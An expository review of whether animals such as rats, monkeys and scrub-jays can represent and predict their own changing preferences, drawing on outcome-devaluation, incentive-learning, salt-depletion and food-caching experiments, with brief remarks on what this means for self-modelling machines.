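# Whether animals can model their own preferences, and what this suggests for self-modelling machines

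## What it means to model one's own preferences

Animals have preferences. A rat, for example, will work harder for one food than for another. People can also usually tell what they like and predict, with some error, what they will want tomorrow or next week. Comparative psychologists, who study cognition across species, disagree about whether any other animal can do this. Philosophers and computer scientists now ask the same question about artificial agents, from small learning programs to language models.

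A preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another, and an agent can have one without representing that it does. A motivational state is a changeable inner condition, such as hunger, thirst or salt need, that alters what an agent values. A preference self-model is an internal representation that an agent uses to predict its own wants, likings or choices. The representation must carry information about what the agent wants or will want, and the agent must use that information when it acts, but the representation need not be conscious or verbal.

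Suppose a woman has just eaten a large lunch and goes shopping for tomorrow's dinner. Four levels of self-representation could affect what she buys.

1. Having a preference. She likes lamb better than fish and takes the lamb. An observer needs only consistent choices as evidence, with price, effort and position on the shelf held equal.
2. Using one's motivational state as a cue. She is full, the food on the shelves looks unappealing, and she buys little. The evidence here is a choice that changes with the inner state while everything outside the agent stays the same. An animal that learned to turn left when hungry and right when thirsty, in an otherwise identical maze, would supply it.
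3. Predicting what one will prefer in another state, or of a new thing. She is full but buys a whole shoulder of lamb, because she will be hungry tomorrow evening. She also passes over a sauce she has never tasted, because she expects to dislike chilli mixed with vinegar. To credit an animal with this, an observer would want to see it choose against its present want and in line with its later one, when past rewards could not have taught it that choice.
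4. Representing the preference as one's own. She thinks that she always buys too little after a big lunch, and corrects for it. Or she reflects that she will want lamb and her husband will not. Behavioural evidence for this is hard to come by. The agent would have to keep its own want apart from someone else's want for the same food, or treat its own forecast as something that could be wrong.

Level three is possible without level four. The shopper could expect the lamb to be delicious tomorrow without thinking about herself at all, as if deliciousness were a property that lamb has in the evening and lacks after lunch. Her forecast would be just as accurate, and she would buy just as much food. An animal might likewise predict its wants as if they were properties of the food, with no idea that they are wants.

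### Planning is not yet self-prediction

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards which actions to take, gives a reason to distinguish planning from self-prediction, even though an animal that plans ahead can seem to need to know what it will want. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares two methods of choosing. A model-free agent stores one number for each action, the long-run reward it expects from that action, and chooses by comparing the numbers. A model-based agent stores a record of what each action leads to. When it has to choose, it works out the values by following the branches of possible consequences to their ends.

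One of their examples is a rat in a box with a lever and a chain. Pressing the lever delivers food A, and pulling the chain delivers food B. If each food is worth 1 to the rat while it is hungry (the numbers here are invented), a model-free agent has stored 1 for the lever and 1 for the chain after training. The experimenter then lets the rat eat its fill of food A, which lowers the value of A to 0.2. The model-free agent's stored values don't change, because they don't record which food they came from, so it keeps pressing as often as it pulls. The model-based agent predicts that the lever will deliver A, now worth 0.2, and that the chain will deliver B, still worth 1, so it pulls the chain. Experimenters run this test, known as outcome devaluation, without delivering any food, so that the rat cannot learn the new value of pressing during the test.

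Real rats behave in both ways. After moderate training, they press less for a food that has lost its value. After long training with a single lever and a single food, they keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit. With two actions and two foods, though, they stay sensitive to the change even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, a part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, removes this sensitivity, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper in the brain, preserves it in rats that would otherwise have formed a habit. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs both methods side by side and uses whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of value. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a second test that accompanies the devaluation test. The experimenter breaks the link between the action and the food, and a rat that presses to get the food stops pressing.

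So rats can look ahead to a particular food and weigh what it is worth. That still leaves them, on this evidence, at level two. The calculation a model-based agent makes for each action *a* is

value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*, *m*-now)

where *P* is the probability of outcome *o* given the action, and *v* is the worth of that outcome in the agent's present motivational state. The agent's model supplies the probabilities. The worth comes from outside the model: the agent consults its appetites as they stand and multiplies. The model could be superb, down to the minute at which the food will drop, and contain nothing about how the appetites themselves will change.

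In a modified version of the experiment, the rat is full of A and must choose today which food the machine will deliver tomorrow. Tomorrow morning, before the delivery, the experimenter will feed it as much B as it can eat. A is now worth 0.2 and B is worth 1, but these values will have swapped by the time the food arrives. A model-based agent that uses its present values pulls the chain and gets a meal of B that it does not want, even if it has correctly predicted the morning feed. To press the lever for A instead, it has to replace v(*o*, *m*-now) with an estimate of v(*o*, *m*-later), which requires predicting both its future state and how that state will change its tastes. An agent that does both, by whatever mechanism, has a preference self-model.

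A designer can include hunger among the variables that a program's world model tracks, and the program could then learn how hunger rises and how it changes the value of food. Whether a program is modelling the world or itself depends on which quantities its model covers, and researchers have mostly been interested in those outside the program. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this emphasis on modelling environments rather than agents among the field's unexamined assumptions.

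### Monitoring a state and thinking about it

Psychologists have written extensively about animals that keep track of their own minds, mostly their memory and confidence, and much of their disagreement is about what this requires. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, separates metacognition from metarepresentation. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity. Metarepresentation is representing another representation and its meaning, as when someone judges "I believe that I solved this problem". It requires concepts of belief and of oneself. On Proust's account, an agent can have metacognition without metarepresentation, and she calls this procedural metacognition. It relies on cues such as how fast an answer comes or how many alternatives come up alongside it. These cues produce a feeling of ease or doubt,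 which determines whether the agent answers or passes.

Her best evidence that the two can occur separately is from young children. In one experiment she reviews, by Paulus and colleagues, children of three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, picked the right partner out of four, and then rated how sure they were on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no different for pairs they remembered and pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had chosen correctly. Bernard and colleagues found that three-year-olds skipped trials they were likely to fail, and that this skill did not correlate with how well they understood false beliefs. A study by Lyons and Ghetti points the other way, since the children's spoken confidence matched their skipping, although the experimenters had first taught them which words went with which feelings.

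For preferences, the distinction means that an animal could use a signal about how much it will want something without ever thinking that it wants anything. That would be enough for level three. However, the evidence on confidence does not show that any animal has such a signal. Proust reserves the term metacognition for activity with an informational goal, such as remembering or telling two patterns apart, and getting hungry is not such an activity. A monkey might be an excellent judge of its own memory and still have no idea how hungry it will be tomorrow.

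Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection more broadly, intending the definition to cover animals, machines and aliens as well as people. An introspective process must be directed at the system's current mental states, represent them, and let the system use that information to control what it is doing. These states include desires, and one of their examples is similar to that of the shopper. A person who notices a strong temptation to overeat may move away from the food. Someone who knows from many such episodes that they are fond of unhealthy food may make a policy of avoiding places that serve it.

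Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take...*, apply this definition to the animal data and conclude that evidence from non-human primates satisfies two of its conditions. Monkeys that decline a hard trial are responding to a current mental state, their own uncertainty, and using it to control their behaviour. Englund and Beran are agnostic about whether the animals represent that state. They suspect that no creature without language could prove that it represents its mental states *as* mental states.

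That requirement is stricter than the one in the definition, as they point out. Kammerer and Frankish require only that the system represent states that are in fact mental, whether or not it classifies them as mental. So the agnosticism concerns level four and gives no reason to doubt that an animal could reach level three.

Stoljar objects in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection* that the definition is too general to mark out a research programme. For preferences it is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only current mental states and the shopper's problem concerns a future one. Almost all the evidence that Englund and Beran cite is about confidence rather than wants. The most relevant experiment they cite found that three of four chimpanzees played with toys more when they had to resist a growing pile of food than when the pile was out of reach.

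### Why the mirror test does not settle the matter

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced a different, well-known test of self-knowledge in 1970. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal uses the reflection to find the mark on its own body. The first subjects were great apes. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) lists later studies of self-recognition in dolphins, elephants, horses, magpies, manta rays and the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, and calls for interpreting the results more carefully.

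To pass the mirror test, an animal has to match a body it sees with the body it feels and moves. It does not have to represent its appetites. A chimpanzee could pass by wiping the paint off its brow, yet be unable to foresee that it will be hungry after a nap. An animal that pays little attention to mirrors, or does not mind a mark, could fail even if it can predict its own hunger. Proust argues more generally that tests with mirrors, tests of memory for past events and tests of confidence draw on different self-representations, rather than on a common store of information about "oneself".

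DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, also treats self-awareness as several capacities rather than one that a single test could reveal. He distinguishes awareness of one's body as one's own from awareness of one's mental states, of one's place in a group, and of one's life as a story. He also separates being hungry from being aware *that* one is hungry. He illustrates this with an imaginary creature that automatically senses a need for food, senses where food is, moves towards it and eats. The creature has a motivational state that steers its behaviour, but it has no model of itself.

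DeGrazia does argue, however, that once a creature is aware of itself as a distinct being that is subject to feelings, its hunger will ordinarily come with an awareness of being hungry. Since he thinks that reptiles, birds and mammals at least have bodily self-awareness, knowledge of one's own hunger would then be very common. The argument depends heavily on the words "subject to feelings", because a lizard that can tell its own tail from a twig may not understand that hunger is something that happens to it. Even if DeGrazia is right, he has established only awareness of present hunger, while the shopper needs to know about tomorrow's.

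The 2025 paper distinguishes self-recognition from what it calls reflective capacities, which include second-order volitions (desires about which of one's desires to act on). It then attributes such volitions to great apes because they seem to deceive one another deliberately. This inference is weak, because an ape that misleads a rival over food only needs to want the food and have some grasp of what the rival will do, without having any attitude toward its own desire.

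### How to test for a preference self-model

If an animal's present and future wants would both lead to the same action, that action is not evidence of prediction. A hungry squirrel that gathers nuts may simply want nuts now. The experimenter therefore needs a case where the two wants lead to different choices, such as a rat that is full of food A today and will be full of food B tomorrow. If the rat chooses A, its choice goes against its present appetite and fits its later one.

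Even that choice has simpler explanations. The rat may press the lever out of habit, because it has pressed it a thousand times. Experimenters can avoid this by having it choose with an action it has never used for these foods. Direct reinforcement is harder to exclude. If the rat goes through the procedure every day, it will sometimes happen to choose A and enjoy the result, and sometimes choose B and be disappointed, and in time it will learn to choose A without forecasting anything. The first trial is therefore stronger evidence than the fiftieth, and the best design keeps the animal from learning the outcome of its choice until the test is over.

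An animal could also make the right choice by following a fixed rule. A rat that always picked the food it had eaten most recently would choose A here and appear to be planning ahead. The experimenter can test for this by changing tomorrow's schedule but not today's. If the morning feed will be A, the right choice is B, but a rat following the rule will still choose A. A rule that usually works could also have evolved rather than been learned, which is a real possibility for food-storing jays, the birds at the centre of the best-known experiments.

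Proust sets out seven rules that Robert Hampton drew up earlier for research on animal confidence. Four concern the design of the experiment. The animal must have a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy, its performance must vary, it must have a second behaviour that regulates the first, and using this second behaviour must improve the results. The other three rule out explanations based on competition between responses, cues in the surroundings, and cues in the animal's own behaviour, such as its hesitation. The requirement to score accuracy also applies to research on preferences, where it is easy to neglect. To find out whether an animal predicted what it would later want, an experimenter has to measure what it wants when the time comes rather than assume it.

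*Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) sets a similar requirement for all kinds of subject, which is that a measure of introspection must separate it from ordinary first-order processing and from response biases, such as a liking for the left-hand lever. Tests of language models must also rule out the possibility that the models are imitating the many descriptions people give of what they want in the text the models learn from.

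Englund and Beran describe the usual practice in their field as ruling out as many alternatives as possible and then accepting the simplest explanation that remains. Passing a test gives some evidence of prediction, but failure is harder to interpret, because the animal may have forgotten the schedule or never worked out that the lever it presses today determines its food tomorrow.

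## How hunger, thirst and salt need change what a rat values

An animal that predicts how hunger will change its tastes must be able to tell when it is hungry. Psychologists test this by making the animal's bodily state the only clue to the right response. Clark Hull reported in 1933 that rats could learn to take one route through a maze when hungry and another when thirsty, although they needed many trials. The response doesn't have to involve food. In the 1980s Terry Davidson gave some rats shocks in a chamber when they had gone 24 hours without food but not when they had recently eaten, and did the reverse with other rats. Each group came to freeze in the state in which it had received shocks, although the chamber was always the same.

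Drugs can produce states that work in the same way. In the 1990s Carey and Fry trained pigs to press one of two levers for food after an injection of pentylenetetrazole, a drug that makes people intensely anxious, and the other after an injection of saline. They then put undrugged pigs into situations they expected to be stressful, and in some of these the pigs pressed the drug lever. The method appeals to people who study animal welfare because it lets an animal indicate a state it cannot describe. But it does not identify the state very exactly, because a pig might be responding to its racing heart or to general agitation, and press the same lever after anything that agitated it.

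These animals are at level two, using a motivational state or something like it as a cue. The state works much like a lamp that signals when pressing the left lever will be rewarded. The experimenter decides which response goes with which state, and the animal learns the rule from the rewards and shocks that follow. A rat that freezes when hungry need not know that hunger makes food more attractive, and a pig that presses the drug lever need not know that anxiety will reduce its appetite. The task also involves only the animal's current state.

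### Learning what a drink is worth when thirsty

A rat that can sense its thirst might be expected to know that thirst makes drinks worth more. Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues at Cambridge found that it often does not know this until it has had the drink while thirsty. The psychologist Edward Tolman had argued in 1949 that animals learn what a food or drink is worth in a given motivational state by consuming it in that state, and Dickinson and G. R. Dawson later named the process incentive learning. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe the experiment in which Dickinson and Dawson demonstrated it:

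1. Some of the rats consumed a sugar solution and food pellets while they were thirsty. The others never had either of them in that state.
2. All the rats then learned, while hungry, to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned the sugar solution and the other earned pellets.
3. The experimenters changed the rats' state from hunger to thirst.
4. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, as in the devaluation test.

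A sugar solution relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, so a thirsty rat should press more if the lever previously delivered the solution. The rats that had consumed both rewards while thirsty did so, but the rats without that experience pressed just as much whichever reward the lever had delivered.

The formula for a model-based agent in the previous section shows what these rats were missing. Written with *U* for the worth of an outcome in any motivational state *m*, it is

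V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*, *m*)

Suppose that each action always delivers its reward, that both rewards are worth 1 to a hungry rat, and that to a thirsty rat the solution is worth 1 and the pellets 0.2 (the numbers are invented). Training while hungry teaches the rat both probabilities, along with U(solution, hungry) = 1 and U(pellets, hungry) = 1, but not U(solution, thirsty) or U(pellets, thirsty). When the experimenters make the rat thirsty, it still uses the values it learned while hungry, so it values both actions at 1. A rat that has tried both rewards while thirsty has learned the missing values, so it values the action that delivers the solution at 1 and the one that delivers pellets at 0.2.

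Even without training, a thirsty rat's body would have responded to a dry pellet in its mouth, so in one sense the missing values were already there. But that response was not available to whatever process determined whether the rat pressed the lever.

Bernard Balleine found the same thing when rats went from hungry to full. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let some of them eat freely before the test. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten those pellets when they were not hungry.

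Lopez and colleagues repeated this with thirst, in two experiments with 16 rats each. The reward was a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution in one experiment and a sugar solution with bitter quinine in the other. For six days the rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and free access to it. Half of them received the solution when thirsty, and half when they had free water. While thirsty, all the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half of each group had free water again. The table gives lever presses as a percentage of those in the last training session, first for the test, when pressing earned no reward, and then for a later session, when it earned the solution again.

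| First had the solution when | Tested when | Presses without reward | Presses with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| full of water | full of water | 40% | 71% |
| thirsty | full of water | 107% | 77% |
| full of water | thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| thirsty | thirsty | 53% | 85% |

Only one of the two groups that were full of water at the test slowed down. Older theories of motivation, such as Hull's, held that thirst drives behaviour directly, so both groups should have slowed. The rats that had only ever had the solution when thirsty pressed as much as in training, even though they no longer needed it. The solution had lost some of its value, since rats that were full of water pressed less for it than thirsty rats did once it was back (last column). This holds for the percentages, but the raw numbers varied too much from rat to rat for the difference to be significant. Each group had eight rats,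 and the main comparison, between the 40 per cent group and the other three together, was significant at the 5 per cent level. The 107 per cent figure was not reliably different from the figures for the two thirsty groups.

Those rats might simply have come to dislike the chamber where they had received the solution. To check, Lopez and colleagues trained 36 rats on a lever and a chain that earned different solutions. Each rat had previously been given one solution when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. When tested while not thirsty, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had been given in that state. Both actions took place in the same chamber, so a dislike of the chamber could not explain the difference.

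One apparent exception fits the theory rather well. In 1996, Shipley and Colwill used a weaker sugar solution and found that rats adjusted to thirst at once, without special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar solution tastes much like water to a rat. Every laboratory rat has drunk water when thirsty, so these rats may have completed their incentive learning before the experiment began.

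### Sugar that makes a rat ill

Illness can lower the value of a food without any change in hunger or thirst. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar in a single session. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, some immediately, so that they associated the sugar with the illness, and others only after a delay.

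Balleine and Dickinson compared two explanations of how illness makes a rat value a food less. If the rat learns that sugar predicts illness, one bout of nausea should make it press the lever less. The illness may instead leave a hidden link between sugar and nausea, so that the rat discovers sugar has become unpleasant only when it next tastes it. The results supported the second explanation. In a test without reward, only the rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness pressed less, while the others kept working for sugar that would have disgusted them.

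Dickinson has described the same thing happening to him on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

Robert Rescorla got a different result. His hungry rats earned pellets with one action and sugar with another, and he paired one of these foods with illness once. They then worked less for that food, although they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a small difference in equipment. In the Cambridge chambers, after pressing the lever, a rat also had to push open a panel to reach the food. Illness reduced panel pushing before the rats tasted the food again, even in rats whose lever pressing had not changed. Rescorla's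 chambers had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last thing his rats did before getting the food. When Balleine and others removed the panel from their own chambers, lever pressing also became directly sensitive to changes in hunger.

They tested this explanation by training rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In a 1995 experiment, rats that had eaten their fill performed the second action less, but they cut back on the first only after eating the reward again while full. The 2005 paper extends the result to illness. Eight rats became ill straight after earning sugar with the two actions, and eight became ill six hours later. In a test the next day, the two groups did not differ on the first action, but the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second one less. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill immediately,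 and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Those rats performed the first action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the second.

The rats' knowledge that the sugar had gone bad was therefore partial. The action just before the sugar changed as soon as the sugar's value did, but the action one step earlier changed only after the rats tasted the sugar again. Once the sugar was back, the rats that had fallen ill straight after earning it soon gave up both actions.

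### A cue for disgusting salt

The strongest evidence that a rat can revalue something it has never tasted in the relevant state comes from salt. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt and few ever run short, so when Robinson and Berridge (2013) made rats salt-deficient in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, the state was new to them. Food would have been less convincing, because a rat often takes the last few bites of a meal when it is nearly full, and so has some experience of food in that state.

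The behavioural experiment used 12 female rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did, so this was Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. The Cambridge experiments used instrumental learning, in which an animal learns that its action earns an outcome.

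After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it after it first appeared. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. More than 80 per cent of them also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good, although their mouths were empty.

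The rats did not receive the salt solution again until after this test. They then responded to it mostly with signs of pleasure, showing about 40 times as many as on any previous day. When given a weaker salt solution overnight, they drank 20.67 millilitres, compared with 2.67 in their normal state. After five days with free access to salt, their bodies had recovered and the lever attracted them much less, though they had not tasted the very salty solution again in the meantime.

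This result is the opposite of the incentive-learning one. These rats were as unfamiliar with the value of salt when salt-depleted as Dickinson and Dawson's rats were with the value of pellets when thirsty, and everything they had learned about the salt was bad. Yet on the first trial they behaved as though they had the right value for it.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive, although this does not explain why they went to the salt lever and ignored the third one. The rats could also conceivably have once been slightly short of salt, eaten faintly salty food, and generalised from that. But such mild experience would have had to outweigh at least 50 disgusting squirts.

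Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) had already reported, in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, that the brain can use a new bodily state to recompute how much a cue is wanted, even when the rat has never liked what the cue predicts. Their cue was a sound, which a rat cannot walk up to and nibble. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward, and found that these fired more only when a rat short of salt heard the sound. Robinson and Berridge looked for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in a separate set of rats. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, the salt lever and salt need together raised Fos by more than 450 per cent, while salt need without the lever produced no significant rise.

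### Why salt is different from sugar water

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt result by separating what a cue predicts from how good that outcome is. On their account, the lever leads the rat to expect a salty taste, and the brain then works out what that taste is worth in the body's present state. If the brain had stored only a value for the lever, that value would have been negative because the earlier squirts were unpleasant, and the need for salt would have given the rat no basis for changing it.

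An earlier model shows why the identity of the taste matters. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, adjust a cue's learned value by a factor κ (kappa) that depends on the state of the body. Leaving aside rewards further in the future, one version of the calculation is

value of the cue now = *r* + log κ

where *r* is the value the animal learned. In the state in which the animal learned it, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the value stays as it was. If *r* is −2 for the salt lever and salt need raises log κ to 5 (again, invented numbers), the value jumps to +3. Multiplying *r* by a positive κ, as another version does, could never turn a negative value into a positive one.

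The model correctly gives the salt lever a value of +3, but unless something restricted κ to salt, it would give the same value to a lever that predicted a bitter taste the rat disliked equally. To adjust each cue's value correctly, the brain has to predict which taste will follow. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the calculation must be model-based at least to that extent, and say nobody has yet worked out the full algorithm.

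The knowledge involved may be simple. Dayan and Berridge mention Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to activate some of the brain regions that respond to the outcome itself, so the lever would arouse something like a faint taste of salt. They also cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports most complex learning, still revalued what they had learned about salt when they became short of it. Evolution may therefore have built the value of salt to a depleted body into older parts of the brain.

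Dayan and Berridge suggest a reason why Dickinson's rats needed to taste the sugar solution. The instrumental system may have to rely on a memory of how good an outcome was in a given state, while the Pavlovian system can compute the value afresh. The two systems also seem to differ in how much they depend on dopamine. Drugs that block it leave instrumental incentive learning intact but weaken the motivating effect of Pavlovian cues.

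Daw and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, in which the brain acts on whichever estimate of value is less uncertain. The thirsty rat's planning system may estimate that the solution is now worth more than the pellets, but with high uncertainty because the state is new. The habit system ignores the new state, so its estimate is no less certain than before and it controls lever pressing. Tasting the solution removes the planning system's uncertainty and lets it take over. Under this proposal, the rat has the updated value before tasting the solution but does not act on it. The illness experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because those rats had earned sugar in only one session, which is very little time to form a habit.

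How close the animal is to the food may also reconcile the results. An inborn rule, roughly "if the body is short of salt, the taste of salt is good", may operate only when the animal predicts that salt is about to arrive. In the salt experiment the squirt followed the lever within seconds, so the prediction was strong. When a rat presses a lever for sugar water, it still has to walk to the opening and push the panel, so its prediction of the taste may be too weak to trigger the rule. The rat then has to rely on a general learned sense that pressing is worthwhile. That sense extends to earlier steps in the sequence, but it reflects the bodily states in which the rat has had the reward before. Dickinson's watermelon fits this account, as does the difference between the lever and the panel.

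An older salt experiment seems to contradict it. Krieckhaus and Wolf found in 1968 that rats newly short of salt pressed a lever more if it had earlier delivered salt, although they too had to go and fetch the salt. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas gave some rats salt solution for pressing and another drink for free, and did the reverse for others. When the rats became short of salt, both groups pressed about equally. Being in a place where they had received salt made the rats more active in general, and they evidently pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on, not because it had produced salt.

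It is hard to tell from the experiments so far whether the type of learning matters or the distance from the food. In the experiments with two actions, the rat had to perform both to get its reward, yet the last one behaved like a response to a Pavlovian cue. Balleine and colleagues take this to mean that Pavlovian processes govern actions close to the reward, but closeness itself could equally explain the result. One way to find out would be to repeat the salt experiment with increasingly long gaps between the lever and the squirt. If the rats stopped finding the lever attractive once the gap exceeded a few seconds, that would support the explanation based on distance. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether the revaluation can bridge a gap in time.

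### Whether immediate revaluation needs a self-model

The salt-depleted rat had never wanted salt in this way before, yet it acted as if it knew that it would like a taste that had always disgusted it. If it did know this about itself, it was at level three, because it was predicting that it would like a familiar taste in a new state.

The rat could have done the same thing without representing its liking. It needed only a prediction that salt was coming, a signal that the body was short of sodium, and a connection that made the predicted taste attractive when that signal was strong. In the formula, the body supplies *m* and evolution supplies U(salt, *m*). No part of the system has to represent that U changes with *m*, just as a thermostat does not have to represent that it switches on more often in winter.

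*Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that keeps separate values for different types of reward and weights each one by how much the animal currently needs that reward. If a cue predicts one unit of food, and the weight for food falls from 1 to 0.2 as the animal eats (invented numbers), the cue's value also falls from 1 to 0.2, even if the animal has not encountered the cue again. The model reproduces an experiment in which animals' dopamine response to a lever was already lower on the first trial after the lever's reward had lost its value. Standard model-free learning cannot lower the response without further experience of the reward.

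*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rapid change in rats. The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from the ventral tegmental area, while the rats responded to cues for food. Once the rats were full, the cues released less dopamine, without any new pairing of cue and food. This happened whether the rats had filled up on the food the cue predicted or on something else.

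The weights in such a model describe the animal's present needs, and researchers who build artificial agents with bodily needs often use similar calculations. These weights could become part of a preference self-model if the agent predicted tomorrow's weights and used them to choose today. Robinson and Berridge did not test for this. Their rats were short of salt when they encountered the lever, and the lever became less attractive when their sodium levels recovered, so its value matched their bodies' current needs both times.

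Incentive learning comes closer to a self-model in one respect, because the rat stores information about its own likings and acts on it. A rat that has drunk the solution both when thirsty and when full of water keeps two values for it, and its present state determines which one it uses. If the rat could also recall the value for a state it was not in, it would have what it needs to choose now for later, which is level three. Lopez and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether rats can do this, because the rats were always tested in the state whose value they needed. Their thirst, or its absence, could have brought back the right memory without any prediction.

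The rats that had never drunk the solution while thirsty provide some evidence against a more general self-model. A rat that understood how thirst changes its tastes would have preferred the lever that delivered the solution without needing that experience. These rats had no usable value for the solution even in the state they were already in, at least when the reward was more than one action away. Whatever they had learned about their preferences seems to have been specific to particular foods and states.

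Food-storing jays are well suited to testing whether an animal can use such knowledge in advance. They lose interest in a food they have just eaten while still wanting others, and they hide food that they will eat hours later.

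## Experiments on storing food for a future need

Eurasian jays get through the winter mainly on food they hid the season before. A jay could hide this food without any idea that it will be hungry later, so the behaviour alone doesn't show planning. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, explain that scrub-jays have separate drives to eat and to store food, and that the drive to store is fairly inflexible. The birds keep hiding food even when they never get any of it back, and they hide stones if they have no suitable food.

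According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, non-human animals cannot act for a future need that differs from their present one. If so, any behaviour that seems to serve the future must be an inborn routine, like hiding stones, or a response to what the animal wants now. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set out the hypothesis in 1997. Ten years later, in *The evolution of foresight*, they still saw no convincing evidence that other animals can imagine themselves in future events. The hypothesis doesn't require people to be good at anticipating their future needs. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, note that people tend to project their present preferences onto the future, like the shopper who buys too little after a big lunch.

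Experimenters can test the hypothesis using specific satiety, the loss of desire for a food just eaten while other foods stay attractive. They can let a bird fill up on one food now and a different food later, which reverses its preference between the two while leaving it willing to eat. If the bird stores food according to its present appetite, it will store the one it will want less later.

### Scrub-jays that were full of the wrong food

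Correia, Dickinson and Clayton published the first experiment of this kind in 2007, using peanuts, dog kibble and western scrub-jays (now also known as California scrub-jays). Earlier work had shown that present appetite affects storing. Jays that fill up on a powdered food, which they cannot hide, then store less of the same food when they get it whole. Simulated birds in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* reproduce effects of specific satiety using only hunger variables that fall as the bird eats.

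For a bird that started with peanuts, each trial went as follows:

1. The bird ate peanuts until it had lost interest in them.
2. It received peanuts and kibble in a form it could store.
3. Before it got its stores back, it filled up on kibble.
4. It recovered what it had hidden, at a time when it wanted peanuts.

Thom and Clayton recount that on trial 1, the birds stored less of the food they were full of. A bird full of peanuts so favoured kibble, which it would not want at recovery. On trials 2 and 3, they write, the birds overcame their present desires and switched to storing the food they would want at recovery. Correia and colleagues concluded that scrub-jays can anticipate a future need and act for it independently of their current motivational state.

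The result on trial 1 does not count against the jays. They could not have known that they would be full of kibble at recovery, so even a bird with perfect insight into its own appetites would have had no reason to store peanuts. Trial 2 was the first on which they could have used such insight, but by then they had been through one recovery, when they wanted any peanuts they had hidden and did not want the kibble. The experience that taught them the schedule also rewarded them for having stored peanuts, so they may simply have repeated what had worked. If they were instead predicting how much they would want peanuts once full of kibble, they were at level three.

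### Did the jays store more of what they would want?

Suddendorf and Corballis objected in 2008 that the jays had not preferred to store the food they would later want more. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) repeat this objection in their review of evidence for animal consciousness, *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*. The objection conflicts with Thom and Clayton's description of a switch. The difference matters because a bird can shift its storing towards the food it will later want without ever coming to prefer storing that food.

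*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of the 2007 experiment as between-subjects, meaning that it compared different birds. Such a comparison does not by itself show which food any bird preferred to store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each jay in one group is full of peanuts and stores 2 peanuts and 10 pieces of kibble on trial 1, then 4 of each on trial 3. Peanuts have gone from 17 per cent of its stores to 50 per cent. If another group, full of peanuts both times, continues to store mostly kibble, comparing the groups will show a clear effect, even though no jay has stored more peanuts than kibble.

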